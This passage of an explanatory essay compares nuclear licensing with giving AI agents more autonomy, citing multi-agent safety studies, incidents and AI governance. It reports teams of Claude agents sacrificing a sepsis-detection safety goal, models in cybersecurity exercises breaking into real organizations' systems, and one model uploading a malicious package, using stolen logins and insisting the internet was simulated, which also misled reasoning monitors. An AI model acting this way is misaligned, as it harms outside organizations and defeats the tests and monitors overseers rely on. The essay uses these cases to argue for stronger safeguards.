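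In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had two goals: catch at least 95 percent of cases, and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. The test group had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people to meet the first goal:

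(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445 per patient

The agents could not meet both goals, so the researchers could see which one the agents sacrificed. In a second task, they had to recommend news articles that would attract many readers but contain little misinformation, which was also impossible with the articles available.

| Model | Change in share of sepsis cases caught, team compared with single agent | Change in share of recommended articles free of misinformation |
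|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | −59 points | −3 points |
| Opus 4.7 | −36 points | −12 to −17 points |
| Opus 4.6 | −35 points | −12 to −17 points |
| Opus 4.1 | About −5 points | −12 to −17 points |
| Sonnet 4.6 | About −1 point | −12 to −17 points |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, dropped 59 points, which means that the team's program missed about 16 or 17 more of the 28 sepsis patients. The same model had the smallest drop on the news article task, so a company that had tested it only on that task would have had little warning of the larger drop on the sepsis task.

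Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis result to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program and less likely to fix a harmful result when they found one. Across the five models, single agents' catch rate was about 24 percentage points higher than teams'. After the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, discovered harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to about 4 points and was no longer statistically significant.

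This explanation is plausible but not settled. Another Claude model labeled the agents' behavior knowing how each run had ended, which could have influenced its labels despite instructions to rely on quoted evidence. The explanation also fit the news task less well. The researchers tested only Claude models and chose tasks with conflicting goals, so the results don't show how often ordinary teams fail.

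Some obvious remedies, including a group chat and having agents review each other's work, did not work reliably. Combining a written safety specification with a "safety lead", one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, worked best. In the sepsis task, this combination raised the share of cases caught by about 32 percentage points compared with the ordinary team.

The online shop could easily miss this kind of change. If it replaced its one agent with nine, each would have the same tools and spending limit as before, so a check of individual permissions would show no change. The envelope should therefore include the number of agents. The remedy needs a review too, because the safety lead in the experiment could edit any file in the project. The shop also should not substitute one agent's review of another for the engineer's, particularly if both agents use the same model.

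### Testing a system that can recognize a test

An AI model, unlike a pump, may behave differently when it detects signs that it is being tested, so good test results may not carry over to real work.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents that illustrate a related problem. During cybersecurity exercises, Claude models had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional company's computers. Every prompt stated that the model had no internet access. But a configuration error in an outside partner's test environment left the internet open, and the models broke into real organizations' systems.

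Like Millstone's safety analysis report, the description of the test boundary did not match the real system. The prompts also did not specify which computers the models were allowed to attack. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because it was reachable and shared a name with the fictional one. When researchers reran parts of the incident with clues that the attack was unauthorized, the model went ahead much less often. A clearly written envelope would therefore have helped in that case.

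It might not have been enough for Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. Throughout, it wrote in its reasoning that the internet was simulated. Clearer signs that it was real did not meaningfully change the model's actions, and it stopped only when the researchers gave it unambiguous proof of this. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased toward whatever let it continue the task.

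Anthropic then built a simulated version of the incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their environment was a simulation. They might behave well in the real world, or they might convince themselves that a real system is simulated, as Mythos 5 apparently did in the original incident.

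The best reply to this objection is to rely less on artificial tests. In the shop's first step, the agent works on real code but its decisions have no effect, and in later steps it has real authority over a limited number of changes. An agent could still behave better when it knows an engineer will check every merge. Random checks after merging, which the agent can't predict, reduce this problem.

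Barriers that don't depend on the agent's behavior help even more. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if its partner had properly isolated the test environments. Nuclear plants have to test their barriers, for example by measuring how much air leaks into the control room. The shop could test its own by regularly trying to reach forbidden systems from the agent's account.

Monitoring software can be another barrier, if it is independent of the agent. Anthropic found that its new monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behavior in the incidents. But monitors that read the models' reasoning afterward would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's claim to be in a simulation misled them too. This is a common-cause failure like the one engineers fear in digital reactor controls. An AI reviewer at the shop should therefore judge the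 code and its effects without seeing the agent's explanation of why they are safe.

### Who could refuse?

The NRC can refuse an uprate, but no US agency has that authority over an AI company's decision to give its agents more freedom, let alone over an online shop's. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that a licensing system for advanced AI would be constitutional, using the NRC and the agencies that approve aircraft and medicines as models. The US government has chosen an approach other than licensing.

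Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that in September 2026 six companies signed a White House agreement based on internal controls and independent audits, which keeps the industry under self-regulation. The companies later agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31 and to have minimum internal standards for safety controls by January 31, 2027. However, Stan (2026) writes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

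Companies also decide how much outsiders can see. OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors in November. In a commentary, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement fell short of an earlier promise to give evaluators the same access as employees. Outside inspection can be valuable even without a power of refusal, because outsiders may find weaknesses that a company's own staff have missed, as Rein and Kaufman (2026) did in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*.

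Nuclear operators also approve many changes themselves, but they can't rewrite the criteria for doing so, whereas the shop could drop its eight questions as soon as they became inconvenient. AI developers can also loosen their own rules, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped a commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate.

A company can create a weaker version of the NRC's authority by contract. The shop's insurer might cover losses from the agent only while it stays within agreed limits, or an outside firm might control the software that grants its permissions. Either could refuse a request from the agent's team. But the shop could change insurers or end the contract, and neither arrangement would protect outsiders whose losses the shop doesn't have to pay for.

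Guerra and Khlaaf argue that the NRC's independence has also weakened. They point to a February 2025 executive order that put its rulemaking under White House oversight, and to the deadlines in Executive Order 14300. Their criticism is a reason to copy the NRC's independence as well as its procedures, since an approval means little if the reviewer isn't free to refuse.

### When the evidence expires

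A reactor stays largely the same for decades, so its operator can collect years of evidence about it, but AI models change within months. The shop needs 15 weeks at step 4 to collect 3,000 merges, and its supplier might release a new model before then. Mythos 5.1 behaved much better than Mythos 5 in Anthropic's simulation, but a later update could just as easily make behavior worse in a way no one had thought to test.

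Measuring the change may also become harder. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models' abilities relevant to AI research are increasing quickly and getting harder to measure.

One answer is to give permission to a particular version of an agent. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) proposes a "Trust Certificate" that links one version to its test evidence. If the shop applied this rule strictly, each new model would return to step 1. That would be safe but would take a lot of work, and the team would have a strong incentive to describe every update as minor.

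Software has an advantage over reactors here because the shop can keep its last 3,000 changes, along with what it learned about each one, and have the new version judge them again overnight. It can also run the old and new versions side by side on the same work and repeat any case where they disagree. The shop sees many small mistakes, while a reactor operator has to plan for accidents so rare that it may never see one. If the new version does at least as well on the old changes, the reviewer could reasonably let it start at step 3.

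Replaying old work is a limited test because the new model may have seen some of that code during training, and past changes can't show how it would use an ability the old version lacked. The shop must also be able to return to the old version if the new one fails, but suppliers retire their models. Before approving an update, the reviewer should ask how long the previous version will remain available and have the engineers ready to take over the reviews after that date.
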